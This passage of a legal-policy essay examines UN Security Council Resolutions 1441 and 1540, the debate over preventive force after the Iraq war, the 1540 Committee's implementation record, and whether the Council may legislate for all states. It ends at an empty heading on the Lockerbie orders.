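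In the preamble, the Council recognized "the threat" that Iraq's non-compliance and the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles posed "to international peace and security". This wording was stronger than that of Resolution 687 of 1991, which mentioned only a threat to peace in "the area". It was still not a plain determination, because the Council put it in the preamble and wrote "recognizing" rather than "determines". The Council arguably did not need a new determination, since it was enforcing the terms of a ceasefire that followed its 1990 finding of a breach of the peace.

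Acting under Chapter VII, the Council decided that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" of its obligations and gave it "a final opportunity to comply". Iraq had thirty days to declare all its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programs. Inspectors from the IAEA and from UNMOVIC, the body that had replaced UNSCOM, could enter any site, including presidential palaces, and interview Iraqis abroad. If Iraq lied in its declaration and failed to cooperate, that would be a further material breach, to be "reported to the Council for assessment", and the Council would meet at once "to consider the situation". The Council also recalled that it had warned Iraq of "serious consequences", a phrase widely taken to include armed force, according to ASIL's *Security Council Resolution 1441 on Iraq's Final Opportunity to Comply*.

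### Did the Council authorize the invasion?

The United States and the United Kingdom invaded Iraq on March 20, 2003. They argued that the Council had already given permission, and the British attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, had summarized the case for Parliament three days earlier. It had four steps:

1. In Resolution 678 of November 1990, the Council authorized states to use "all necessary means" to free Kuwait, to enforce later resolutions and to restore peace in the area.
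2. Resolution 687 suspended that authority in return for Iraq's disarmament, but did not end it.
3. A material breach, a term from treaty law for a violation serious enough to release the other side, revives the authority.
4. In Resolution 1441 the Council found such a breach, and it required only a further discussion before states used force, not a further decision.

The text of Resolution 1441 gives this argument some support. The Council recalled both the 1990 authorization and the ceasefire terms in the preamble, and it promised to "consider" a new breach, not to decide how to respond.

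The opposing argument is that the Council had set the terms of the ceasefire, so only the Council could decide whether the ceasefire was over. It had also reserved the "assessment" of any new breach for itself. And in 2002 it did not use the words "all necessary means", which it had used to authorize force in 1990.

The United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002) summarizes how members had explained their votes in November. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, said the resolution contained no "hidden triggers" and no "automaticity" on the use of force. But he added that if the Council failed to act, the resolution would not stop any state from defending itself or enforcing UN resolutions. The British ambassador, Jeremy Greenstock, also denied any automaticity and said that a further breach would return to the Council for discussion.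 France expected the Council to decide on a course of action when it met to discuss such a breach. Mexico's ambassador said force was valid only as a last resort, "with prior, explicit authorization of the Council". Syria said it had voted yes after the sponsors assured it that nobody would use the resolution as a pretext for an attack.

The vote was unanimous partly because members read the text differently. The American and British reading is possible but less convincing than the other, because the United States had asked for an authorization and not received one, and a twelve-year-old permission to free Kuwait is a weak basis for overthrowing Iraq's government. In early 2003 the two governments and Spain proposed another resolution. Their draft, which CBS News published, accused Iraq of false statements and omissions in its declaration. They withdrew it without a vote after France made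 clear it would oppose it. Goldsmith himself had advised in confidence on March 7 that a further resolution would be the safest legal course. In 2004 Annan called the war illegal.

Goldsmith wrote in the same advice that international law did not recognize a right to use force against a threat that was not imminent. The public case for the war was largely preventive, but the main legal defense of the war was that the two governments were enforcing the Council's decisions.

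### What the Iraq Survey Group found

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq had biological weapons and probably also had chemical weapons, perhaps 500 tons of them. They also thought that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program and could build a bomb by the end of the decade.

After the invasion, the US defense secretary and the director of central intelligence set up the Iraq Survey Group to find these weapons. The group worked from May 2003 to September 2004, according to the CIA. Its head, Charles Duelfer, told a Senate committee in October 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and ended its nuclear weapons program after the 1991 war, as Kerr reports in *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*. Duelfer could not rule out that some old weapons remained or that someone had moved materials abroad, but he thought it unlikely, RFE/RL reported.

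The agencies made these mistakes about a country that UN inspectors had searched for seven years. Their errors show how risky it is to let the size of a possible harm make up for weak evidence. Council members shared some of the suspicion, as the preamble of Resolution 1441 shows, so collective decisions can rest on the same mistake. But the Council had also sent inspectors. On March 7, 2003, the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that the inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons program. There was no such program, and the invasion cut the inspections short.

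According to PBS's *Report Shows No WMD in Iraq*, Duelfer concluded that Saddam Hussein's main aim, apart from survival, was to end UN sanctions, and that he hoped to rebuild his arsenal afterward. Duelfer's findings therefore do not show that Iraq was harmless. A supporter of the war could argue that sanctions would have collapsed sooner or later. That argument concerns what Iraq might have done years later, which is the kind of danger the High-level Panel then addressed.

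### The High-level Panel's rule

The Stanley Center's *Capturing the 21st Century* (2004) described the deadlock over Iraq as a crisis for the United Nations. In November 2003 Annan formed the High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change, with sixteen members under Anand Panyarachun, a former prime minister of Thailand. The United Nations published the panel's report, *A More Secure World*, in December 2004.

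The Panel accepted that a state may take military action before it is attacked if the attack is imminent, no other means would stop it, and the response is proportionate. The harder case was a danger that was "not imminent but still claimed to be real", and the Panel gave the example of a state that acquires the ability to make nuclear weapons "with allegedly hostile intent". It fairly presented the argument for striking such a state, which was that the harm might be too great to risk waiting, and that an early strike might prevent a nuclear war or avoid the fallout from bombing a working reactor.

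The United Nations panel answered that a government with good arguments and good evidence for preventive force should take them to the Council, which can authorize it if it chooses. If the Council refuses, the panel said, there will "by definition" be time to try persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment, and then to consider force again. The panel would not let states decide alone, because in a world full of perceived threats, "allowing one to so act is to allow all". It saw no need to rewrite or reinterpret Article 51.

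The Panel thought the Council's power was much wider. Under Chapter VII, the Council can act on a threat that is present, imminent or more distant. The threat may come from a government or a group it shelters, and from an act or an omission. In the Panel's view, Israel could not lawfully bomb the Osirak reactor on its own in 1981, but the Council could have authorized a strike if it had judged the reactor a threat to the peace.

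Because the Council's power is so wide, the Panel proposed five tests for using it:

- **Seriousness of threat:** the harm must be clear and serious enough to justify force.
- **Proper purpose:** the main aim must be to stop the threat, whatever other motives are present.
- **Last resort:** the Council must have explored every non-military option and have reasonable grounds to believe that none will work.
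- **Proportional means:** the scale, length and intensity of the action must be the minimum needed.
- **Balance of consequences:** force must have a reasonable chance of success and be unlikely to do more harm than inaction.

These tests address whether the Council should use force, not whether it legally can. The Panel admitted that the tests would not give "push-button predictability", but they are useful for locating disagreements. The invasion of Iraq does badly on the first and third, since the evidence was disputed and inspectors were still at work. The Panel also wanted credible evidence of both "capability and specific intent" before any preventive action. Many governments could build dangerous weapons, so intent would often be harder to prove than capability.

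### What governments accepted

Annan adopted the Panel's rule in *In Larger Freedom*, his March 2005 report to the General Assembly. He wrote that Article 51 fully covers imminent threats and that lawyers "have long recognized" this. Where threats are "not imminent but latent", he wrote, the Charter gives the Council full authority to use force, "including preventively". He asked the Council to adopt a resolution setting out principles close to the Panel's five tests. He was too confident about Article 51, because some lawyers still insist that an attack must have begun before a state may defend itself. But he distinguished more clearly than anyone had before between the threats that states may act against on their own and those they must leave to the Council.

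World leaders were more cautious. More than 150 of them met in New York that September and approved the World Summit Outcome, which the UN General Assembly adopted as a resolution. They reaffirmed that the Charter's provisions "are sufficient to address the full range of threats to international peace and security" and that the Council has authority to "mandate coercive action". They did not distinguish imminent threats from latent ones, and they left out the five tests.

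A government could accept the word "sufficient" whatever it thought about preventive force. Kirgis (2005), in *International Law Aspects of the 2005 World Summit Outcome Document*, reads the passage to mean that the Charter needs no amendment. He thought the leaders were "possibly, but not clearly" also ruling out any use of force other than in self-defense or with Council authorization. The leaders also dropped the draft's paragraphs on disarmament and non-proliferation.

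Governments did not agree to the Panel's rule, so it is influential advice. The summit text supports the part about the Council's broad power over threats. The part that bars states from using preventive force alone rests on the wording of Article 51 and on rulings such as the International Court of Justice's judgment against Uganda, which came three months after the summit.

### When the Council cannot agree

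The main objection to the Panel's rule is that the Council often fails to act, so a state that has to wait for it may be left exposed. Feinstein and Slaughter (2004) made this case in *A Duty to Prevent*, published in *Foreign Affairs*. They proposed a collective duty to keep weapons of mass destruction from governments whose rulers face no internal checks on their power. States would start early, with diplomacy, incentives and sanctions, and use force only as a last resort.

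Feinstein and Slaughter agreed that the Council could already call such a government a threat to the peace. They wanted a recognized duty that would shift the burden of proof from suspicious states to the states they suspect. They preferred that the Council enforce it, but because of the Council's "propensity for paralysis", they would let others act if it failed: first the regional organization most affected, then another one such as NATO, and finally a coalition or a single state.

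Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister who also sat on the High-level Panel, replied in April 2004. In *Uneasy Bedfellows*, Evans (2004) objected that the duty judged governments by what they are rather than what they do. Feinstein and Slaughter would apply it to North Korea but not to China, and Evans suspected this was because China was too big to confront. He went further than the Panel later did, in that he was open to self-defense against some attacks that were not imminent. But he argued that a state needs more multilateral support as the threat becomes less imminent and the evidence weaker, and that this support should come from the Council. Slaughter conceded in *The duty to prevent* that the Iraq war had not fully met any of the criteria she had proposed, above all because nobody had found the weapons.

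Doyle (2008), in *Striking First*, sought a middle position between the Bush administration's doctrine and customary law, arguing that neither was adequate. According to the Cato Institute's review of the book, also titled *Striking First*, he found the *Caroline* standard "too extreme" because it leaves states too little time to protect themselves, but warned that vague standards of prevention are "much too likely to be self-serving". He proposed four standards: lethality (how many people the threat could kill), likelihood (how probable it is), legitimacy (whether the response is necessary and proportionate), and legality. States would still go to the Council, but in rare cases one could act alone. The reviewer thought this a "very radical change to existing norms". The proposal also lets the state that wants to strike judge how likely the threat is, a judgment American intelligence got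 wrong in 2002.

The High-level Panel had already conceded much of the complaint about the Council. It wrote that the Council's decisions had often been "less than consistent" and "less than persuasive", and that the Council had not worked as a collective security system during the Cold War. The Panel's answer was to reform the Council from within, because it argued that letting states bypass the Council would make it irrelevant. The Council has not been reformed, and its five permanent members still hold the veto, so this part of the answer is weak.

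The Panel's better argument was that when a danger is not imminent, there is time for other measures. But the time for prevention may run out long before any attack. A state can finish a bomb or bury its enrichment plant years before it attacks anyone, and Feinstein and Slaughter pointed out that undoing a nuclear program is far harder than preventing one. By then, only deterrence and containment may be left. These are often enough against a government that wants to survive, but they are much less reliable against terrorists. The Panel's argument did hold for Iraq, which had no stockpiles and no active nuclear program. A few more months of inspections there would have cost far less than the war.

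## Resolution 1540, from 2004 to today

Deterrence works poorly against terrorists, so states have more reason to keep weapons from reaching them. On April 28, 2004, all fifteen members of the UN Security Council voted for *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, which requires every country to try to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of private groups and individuals. It is a general resolution, meaning it binds all states on a type of danger, names no country and has no end date. The Council had passed a similar resolution on terrorist financing in September 2001, but never one on weapons.

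### The gap in the treaties

The main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons deal mostly with what governments do. The conventions that ban biological and chemical weapons also require their members to stop people on their territory from making such weapons. The NPT has no such requirement, and none of the three treaties binds a country that has not joined it. A group that wanted a weapon could therefore look for a country with no law against making one.

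Governments could have closed this gap with a new treaty, but Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, notes that negotiations on a nuclear terrorism convention had stalled in the General Assembly's legal committee. The Conference on Disarmament had also been deadlocked for years over fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb. Meanwhile, Osama bin Laden had reportedly called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty.

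There was also evidence of a market for nuclear parts. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, was at the center of an international network that, RFE/RL reported, sold such parts to North Korea and Libya. In October 2003 the United States and its partners intercepted the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound for Libya with parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. A factory in Malaysia had made the parts for the network. A supplier could evidently spread the work across several countries and choose ones with weak export controls.

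The interception strengthened the case for a resolution that President Bush had already proposed a few weeks earlier. On September 23, 2003, he had asked the Council to call on all UN members to make proliferation a crime, adopt strict export controls and secure sensitive materials within their borders. Two days later the British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, complained that the Council had not addressed proliferation for ten years. In fact, it had done so in its 1998 resolution on India and Pakistan.

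### Seven months of drafting

The five permanent members negotiated privately among themselves from October 2003 until March 2004, but drafts leaked often, and at times a new one appeared every three or four days. According to Datan, the negotiators first added Chapter VII to the text between December 16 and 19, applying it to the two paragraphs on national laws and domestic controls. By January they had extended it to every operative paragraph.

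The hardest point for China was interdiction, which means stopping and searching ships and other transport. In May 2003 Bush had announced the Proliferation Security Initiative, a group of governments that would intercept shipments of weapons and related materials. The initiative had no legal instrument of its own. The December drafts would have given it some support, because in them the negotiators asked governments to work together to stop shipments that could aid proliferation, and to "interdict" them "if necessary".

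China doubted that interdiction, or searching other countries' ships at sea, was legal, because a ship on the high seas normally answers only to the country whose flag it flies. In the draft of March 24, 2004, the negotiators replaced the reference to interdiction with a call for "cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking". China then became the last permanent member to accept the text. Its ambassador, Wang Guangya, told the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004) that the reference was removed at his delegation's request.

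The deleted sentence would probably not have created a new right to board ships, because it only called on states to act, and to do so within international law. But governments could have cited it as the Council's approval of what they were already doing. China had reason to be careful about wording, given how the United States and the United Kingdom had used Resolution 1441 a year earlier.

Other changes came after the draft reached the ten elected members in March. Early versions did not mention disarmament, which annoyed states without nuclear weapons, and the sponsors added two references to it in the preamble. They also dropped the words "illicit acquisition", which could have implied that some ways of acquiring such weapons were lawful. The United States had resisted a follow-up committee and agreed to one only two weeks before the vote.

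### The open debate

Six governments (Canada, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland) asked the Council to hear from the wider UN membership before it voted. The Council held a meeting for this on April 22, and more than a quarter of UN members asked to speak. The first speaker, Lauro Baja of the Philippines, said that his country made no such weapons "and has therefore nothing to proliferate", but would have the same obligations as countries that made them.

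Nearly everyone supported the resolution's aim. The objections, summarized in the United Nations' *Speakers in Security Council Debate on Weapons of Mass Destruction Express Doubts* (2004), were mainly about the Council's role. Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, questioned whether the Council had the right to prescribe laws to member states. He also said that the threat from private groups was not imminent, that existing treaties already dealt with it, and that a body in which "five states which retain nuclear weapons also possess the right to veto" should not oversee non-proliferation.

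Akram's point about the treaties was fair for chemical and biological weapons but weak for nuclear ones, and Pakistan had not joined the NPT in any case. Whether the danger was imminent mattered little, because a threat to the peace does not have to be imminent. His complaint about the veto was harder to answer, because the permanent members had written most of a text that would bind everyone else, and each of them could block any later attempt to enforce it against itself.

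India objected in the debate and in writing. In a *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India*, V. K. Nambiar wrote that the Council was increasingly taking on "legislative and treaty-making powers" that the Charter did not give it. India would not accept obligations from treaties it had not joined. It also would not accept outside standards on matters for its parliament if they conflicted with its constitution or national interests. South Africa called it unjust for the Council to rewrite every country's laws. It also criticized the draft for addressing proliferation by private groups but not by states.

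Algeria's ambassador, Abdallah Baali, also said that the Charter gives the Council no mandate to legislate, but he accepted the draft as an exceptional response to an urgent danger. Spain, one of the sponsors, openly said that the Council was legislating for the whole international community and argued that it should therefore act by consensus. Lawyers still disagree about whether the Council may legislate in this way.

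Brazil and Algeria wanted to drop Chapter VII, or at least confine it to the first three paragraphs. They argued that Article 25 already obliges members to carry out the Council's decisions under any chapter. That reading is reasonable, but Chapter VII arguably still mattered, because criminal law is a core domestic matter and the Charter bars the UN from intervening in such matters except through enforcement measures under that chapter.

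Many speakers feared that some government would later treat the words "Chapter VII" as permission to use force. The British representative, Adam Thomson, replied that the draft was not about coercion and authorized no enforcement action. He said it invoked Chapter VII because the Council was dealing with a threat to international peace and because doing so made the duties binding. The text supports him, since the Council did not authorize "all necessary means" and reserved "further decisions" for itself.

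The sponsors also assured members that the resolution would not apply to past conduct, which Pakistan must have welcomed so soon after the Khan affair. Pakistan voted in favor. According to the United Nations record of the adoption, its delegation said it shared the resolution's central objective but complained of "a long process of restricted consultations among the five permanent members".

### What every state must do

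The UN Security Council opened Resolution 1540 by affirming that the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and of their means of delivery, "constitutes a threat to international peace and security". Council members had said almost the same in their 1992 statement, but this time the Council said it in a resolution under Chapter VII. The sentence can reasonably be read as a determination under Article 39, even though it is in the preamble and uses "affirming" rather than "determining", because the Council stated outright that the threat exists and then relied on it to issue binding orders.

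Those orders are in the first three operative paragraphs. The first forbids states to give "any form of support" to non-State actors that try to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use the weapons. The second requires states to adopt and enforce laws that forbid any non-State actor to do these things. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and financing. The words "in particular for terrorist purposes" make terrorism the main concern but not a condition, so the ban also covers a dealer who only wants money.

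The third paragraph concerns materials and trade, and it takes the most work to carry out. Each state must have:

- systems to account for and secure sensitive items while people are producing, using, storing or transporting them;
- physical protection for those items;
- border controls and policing against illegal trafficking and brokering;
- controls on exports, transit and re-export, and on the financing and transport behind them, with checks on the final user and penalties for violations.

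The controls have to be "appropriate" and "effective", but the Council did not define either word. France defended this approach in the debate, saying the Council would set the goals and let each state choose its own measures and penalties. That made the resolution easier for countries with very different legal systems to accept, but it also makes it hard to tell when a state has done enough.

Most of the remaining paragraphs are requests. The Council "calls upon" states to draw up lists of controlled goods, strengthen the treaties they have joined, work with industry and cooperate against trafficking. It also invites states that are able to help to assist those that lack the laws, experience or resources to comply.

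### Three definitions in a footnote

The Council defined three terms for the purposes of this resolution only. It did not define "proliferation" or "terrorist", or the weapons themselves.

Resolution 1540 defines "means of delivery" as "missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems" that can carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and are "specially designed for such use". The definition therefore excludes piloted aircraft, ordinary vans and drones sold for photography, even though a terrorist could use any of them. A wider definition would have covered a large part of the world's transport industry.

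The resolution defines a "non-State actor" as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State". The word "lawful" matters most for officials who sell secrets or equipment for themselves, because they count as non-State actors if the government has not authorized the sale. Datan doubts that the definition would have covered Khan, whose network was so closely tied to the Pakistani state that it was unclear who had approved what. By Pakistan's account, the state had no part in the sales, in which case the definition would have covered him.

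"Related materials" are materials, equipment and technology that could be used to design, develop, make or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. They count only if a multilateral treaty or arrangement covers them or a country has put them on its national control list. Besides uranium and nerve agents, the definition covers many machines and chemicals that also have civilian uses. Because it depends partly on national lists, which the Council encouraged but did not require, a pump or a chemical can be a related material in one country but not in its neighbor.

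### A broad finding and narrower duties

The resolution opens by calling the spread of these weapons a threat to international peace, which covers their spread to any new holder, including a government. The duties it imposes are narrower. Paragraphs 1 and 2 concern only non-State actors, and paragraph 3 requires each state to control sensitive items under its own jurisdiction. None of them orders a government to give up its own weapons or stop a program. Paragraph 5 adds that the duties do not change any state's rights or obligations under the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

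India, Pakistan, Israel and the five permanent members could therefore keep their nuclear weapons without breaching the resolution. A new government program would fit the description of a threat in the resolution's opening sentence, but the Council would have to pass a separate resolution on that country to order its government to stop. The first such resolution after 1540 was on North Korea, in 2006.

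The 2004 finding still went much further than the one in 1977, which relied on South Africa's conduct. The Council did not have to show that any country had behaved badly or that anyone was about to attack. The danger was that people nobody could yet identify might acquire weapons that might not yet exist, and the Council responded by requiring every state to regulate what happens on its own territory.

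### The Committee's count

The Council set up the 1540 Committee, made up of all fifteen Council members, to follow how states carried out the resolution, and called upon states to report within six months. The Committee had received 112 national reports by the spring of 2005 and 129 by April 20, 2006, according to its first report, published by the United Nations. At the time of the 2016 review, the Committee said that 91 percent of all member states had reported. Mozambique's report later brought the total to 185 of 193. The total stayed at 185 from at least March 2023 to March 2026, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing by an independent organization that follows the Council.

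Horn Observer's *Somalia Fails to Submit Mandatory UNSCR Report on Preventing Terrorist Access* names the eight states that have never reported: Chad, Eswatini, The Gambia, Guinea, Mali, Mauritania, North Korea and Somalia. North Korea has obvious reasons not to report. Most of the others are poor, and several are fighting insurgencies, so a shortage of officials and money is a more likely explanation than defiance. The word "mandatory" in the headline is too strong, because the Council requires states to adopt the laws and controls but only "calls upon" them to report.

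The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of compliance, because a state can report that it has done almost nothing. The Committee's matrices, which are tables of the laws and measures each country has in place, are a better guide. For the 2016 review, the Committee examined the matrices of all 193 members. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation (1540 Committee)* (2016) reports that this showed a seven percent rise in recorded measures over five years. The United Nations (2016) likewise reported that states had adopted more legally binding measures but had made too little progress in securing materials.

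A seven percent rise in five years is slow for duties that were already binding in 2004. The figure also counts laws whether or not they are enforced, and part of the rise may come from better record-keeping. The 1540 Committee warns on each matrix that the document is "not a tool for measuring compliance" and uses the matrices mainly to arrange assistance.

The Council ordered every state to establish export controls, but 22 years later compliance is uneven. Malaysia, where the Khan network had its centrifuge parts made, passed a Strategic Trade Act in 2010. But *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, reports that only six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have enacted national export control laws.

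### A committee without penalties

The 1540 Committee can ask a state for information, match that state with a donor, and report to the Council. It cannot impose sanctions or order inspections. The Council would have to adopt a new decision to punish anyone, and it has never imposed sanctions on a state for failing to carry out Resolution 1540.

In practice, the work is mostly training and advice. In 2025 the Committee took part in 26 outreach events, and it recently published its first technical guide to export controls. By August 2025, according to the United Nations' *9973rd Meeting*, 48 states had submitted voluntary plans for carrying out the resolution, up from 38 in early 2023. By March 2026, 157 states had named an official as a point of contact. A single plan can take considerable work. More than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and institutions attended Costa Rica's workshop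 on its plan in April 2026.

India now helps run this system. In February 2026, for the second year running, its government and UNODA trained officials from nine Asian and African countries in the resolution and in trade controls. India has not withdrawn its objection to the Council acting as a legislature, but it has always shared the aim, and the resolution's loose wording lets it comply through its own laws. A stricter resolution with penalties might have met much more resistance, but it might also have brought faster results in states that could have complied but made no effort to.

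States' duties under the resolution have no end date, but the Council must periodically renew the Committee's mandate. The mandate was initially for two years, and the Council renewed it in 2006 and 2008. In Resolution 1977 of April 2011, the Council extended it for ten years and required two comprehensive reviews. In Resolution 2325 of December 2016, it endorsed the first review and again urged states to strengthen their controls. Resolution 2663 of November 30, 2022, extends the mandate until November 30, 2032, and requires the next comprehensive review by December 2027.

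Preparations for that review have begun, but the Committee is short of people. By the time of its annual briefing to the Council on March 16, 2026, members had not agreed on a chair for the year, so the United States gave the briefing as that month's Council president. Only six of the nine posts in the Committee's Group of Experts were filled. Every Council member at the meeting called the resolution important.

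Committee members disagree about how freely the experts should work. The experts' proposals go to the Committee under a no-objection procedure, so any one of its fifteen members can stop them. This gives each member something close to a veto, although the formal veto does not apply in the Committee. Security Council Report writes that the United States wants less oversight of the experts, while Russia insists on the Committee's "strict direction". In November 2025 the United States complained that one member's opposition had kept the experts from attending regional meetings.

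## Whether the Council may make general law and who can review it

In 2004 India objected both to Resolution 1540 and to the Council's growing tendency to make general law. The Council had already imposed general rules on every state in Resolution 1373, adopted seventeen days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Lawyers still disagree about whether the Charter allows such rules and, if it doesn't, whether any court could stop the Council.

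### What made the two resolutions new

In Resolution 1373, the Council ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and give terrorists no support. It also set up a Counter-Terrorism Committee to check what states had done. Many of the financial rules came from a 1999 convention that had not yet entered into force because only four states had ratified it. The resolution made those rules binding on all UN members. It did not define terrorism, so each government could largely apply its own definition.

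The Council had already taken ambitious measures in the 1990s, when it administered territories, set up criminal tribunals and drew a border. But Marschik (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislator*, points out that each of those measures concerned a conflict in a particular place, whereas the duties in Resolution 1373 were "general and abstract". Like Resolution 1373, the arms embargo on South Africa bound every state, but it concerned one country, and the Council lifted it when apartheid ended. Resolutions 1373 and 1540 name no country or situation and have no end date.

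Some writers use "legislative" more loosely. Hou (2023) includes resolutions against migrant smuggling, although the best known, from 2015, covered ships off Libya and initially lasted a year. Wang (2025), in *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council*, includes Resolution 1422 of 2002, which shielded some peacekeepers from the International Criminal Court for twelve months. Under the stricter definition, the clearest later examples are two resolutions on people who travel abroad to join terrorist groups. The first, in 2014, required states to make such travel a crime, and the second, in 2017, added duties concerning fighters who return.

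### The case for a general power

The Charter's text offers a strong argument that the Council may make general law. Article 39 refers to "any threat to the peace" and does not say that the threat must come from a particular country or crisis. Ahlström, in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, replies to lawyers who think it must that this requirement comes from the Council's past practice, not the article's wording. Article 41 gives only examples of the measures the Council may take, so those measures can include a general rule. He concludes that nothing in the Charter puts Resolution 1540 "manifestly" beyond the Council's powers, which leaves open the possibility of a less obvious defect.

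*The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force* is more confident that the Council may make general law. It rejects sorting the Council's acts into legislative, executive and judicial ones, because those labels come from national constitutions and the Charter does not use them. It argues that the test is whether the Council has found a threat and chosen a measure to deal with it. On this view, terrorism can be a constant threat with no single location, so a standing rule against it is a reasonable response.

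Supporters also point to urgency, since changing the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons would have taken years of difficult negotiation. Informal groups of exporting countries could change their rules quickly, but they had few members. The Australia Group, which controls exports useful for making chemical and biological weapons, had little more than thirty member states (Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 2004). Even India recognized a "time imperative" in going to the Council. Paul Szasz, a former UN lawyer, had welcomed lawmaking by the Council in 2002 because ordinary treaty-making was too slow.

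Urgency is a good reason for the Council to make rules before a treaty is ready, but not to make them permanent. The General Assembly adopted the long-stalled convention on nuclear terrorism in April 2005, only a year after Resolution 1540. The resolution was still needed, because the convention binds only the states that join it and does not cover chemical or biological weapons. But the convention's adoption so soon afterward suggests that the Council could have set an end date for its rules and asked governments to negotiate a replacement.

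The third argument is that states have accepted the practice. Council members negotiating the 2017 resolution on returning fighters argued about the cost of border technology and the wording of the crimes but, according to *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force*, took the Council's authority for granted. Later practice can matter in law, as it did in 1971, when the International Court of Justice relied on it in accepting that an abstention is not a veto.

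Ahlström suggests judging acceptance by how far states carry out the rules. By that measure, the record on Resolution 1540 is mixed. Governments seldom call the resolutions invalid, even when they complain about the burden, and this is also evidence of acceptance. But it is weaker evidence than consent, because a small state gains little by challenging the permanent members over a rule it broadly supports.

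### The case against

Opponents reply that the drafters designed Chapter VII for emergencies and gave the Council something like police powers. On this view, the Council can stop a war or press a dangerous government to change course, but it cannot make general rules for all states. Matthew Happold, an international lawyer, argued in 2003 that the Council may use Chapter VII only in response to a specific situation. The chapter's structure gives his argument some support, since it moves from a finding to provisional measures, sanctions and force. But the drafters did not include the words "a particular situation" in Article 39, which would have made this limit explicit.

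A more precise objection is that the Council may exceed its powers if it tries to regulate armaments in general. Under Article 11, the General Assembly may recommend principles on disarmament. Under Article 26, the Council is responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments and submitting them to UN members, who can presumably reject them. Jochen Frowein and Nico Krisch suggest this limit from these articles in a commentary on the Charter that Ahlström cites. They distinguish general regulation from disarming a particular country, as the Council did with Iraq in 1991.

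This objection does not apply to Resolution 1373 and has limited force against Resolution 1540, which does not restrict governments' own arsenals. It would be much stronger against a general resolution that limited what every government could build. A supporter of such a resolution could answer that Article 26 describes planning in ordinary times and does not restrict Chapter VII, under which the Council responds to threats. No court has had to choose between these readings.

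The most widely supported objection in 2004 was about consent. A state can refuse to join a treaty, and can often attach reservations or withdraw, but it has none of these options under a binding resolution. India asked "who will monitor the monitors?" and warned that the Council was upsetting its balance with the General Assembly. The veto also makes a bad rule hard to remove, because any permanent member could block the new resolution needed to repeal Resolution 1373 or 1540.

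The Council has also overridden a state's lack of consent in particular cases. In 2007 it brought into force an agreement for a tribunal on the murder of Rafik Hariri, a former prime minister of Lebanon, after Lebanon's parliament had failed to ratify it. The Lebanese prime minister had asked the Council to do this, whereas the permanent members drafted Resolution 1540 without first asking Pakistan or India.

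Critics add that the permanent members make rules for others and exempt themselves. Resolution 1422 supports this better than Resolution 1540, which imposes the same duties on all states. The United States, which had not joined the International Criminal Court, threatened to end UN peacekeeping missions unless the Council protected its personnel from the court. The resolution exempted peacekeepers from any country outside the court. Brazil, Canada, New Zealand and South Africa protested in a joint letter. The Council renewed the exemption in 2003 but not in 2004. When it referred Darfur and Libya to the court, in 2005 and 2011, it again exempted some personnel from countries that had not joined.

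### Where the two sides overlap

Supporters of the Council's power to make general law accept that it has limits. Even *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force* accepts that the Council must stay within the Charter. It also reports a widely held view that the Council cannot override *jus cogens*, the small group of rules that no state may set aside, such as the bans on genocide and slavery. Talmon (2005) defends the power in *The Security Council as World Legislature* but says the Council should use it sparingly and impose only duties proportionate to the threat.

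Some opponents of Council legislation would tolerate exceptions, as Algeria did with Resolution 1540. Wang rejects any legislative power but would still treat the two existing resolutions as binding. That position is awkward in theory, because a misuse of power is normally a reason to doubt that an act is binding. It is easier to defend in practice, because many national laws now depend on the resolutions.

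Wang also argues that the Council has learned from the reaction to Resolution 1540 and has largely avoided such texts over the past decade. The trend seems real, despite the 2017 resolution. In April 2024, for example, Russia vetoed an American and Japanese draft on nuclear weapons in outer space. But the veto is a poor substitute for a legal limit, because it protects other states from a general rule only when a permanent member also opposes it.

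### The Namibia opinion

No court has general authority to strike down Council decisions. When governments drafted the Charter, they considered letting the International Court of Justice (ICJ) rule on the validity of UN acts, but decided against it. Only states can be parties to cases before the ICJ, so nobody can sue the Council there. Judges have considered the Council's decisions only when they needed to in order to resolve another question.

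South Africa governed Namibia, then called South West Africa, under a mandate from the League of Nations. The General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966, and in 1970 the Council declared South Africa's continued presence illegal. It then asked the ICJ what legal consequences followed for other states. France and South Africa objected that the General Assembly had exceeded its powers.

In its *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971*, the ICJ wrote that it "does not possess powers of judicial review or appeal" over UN decisions, but that it would consider the objections as part of its reasoning. It then found that the General Assembly had been entitled to end the mandate, and that the Council's decisions conformed to the Charter's purposes and principles and were binding. The judges therefore examined whether the decisions were lawful, although they claimed no power to annul them.

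The ICJ quoted with approval a 1947 statement by the UN secretary-general that the "only limitations" on the Council's powers are the principles and purposes in Chapter I of the Charter. These are broad and include human rights, self-determination and the equality of states. The opinion is less useful on Article 39, because the judges did not have to say what counts as a threat. The Council had not made a determination under that article in Resolution 276, the main text at issue, and the ICJ found the Council's authority for the resolution in Article 24, which gives the Council primary responsibility for peace.

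### The Lockerbie orders

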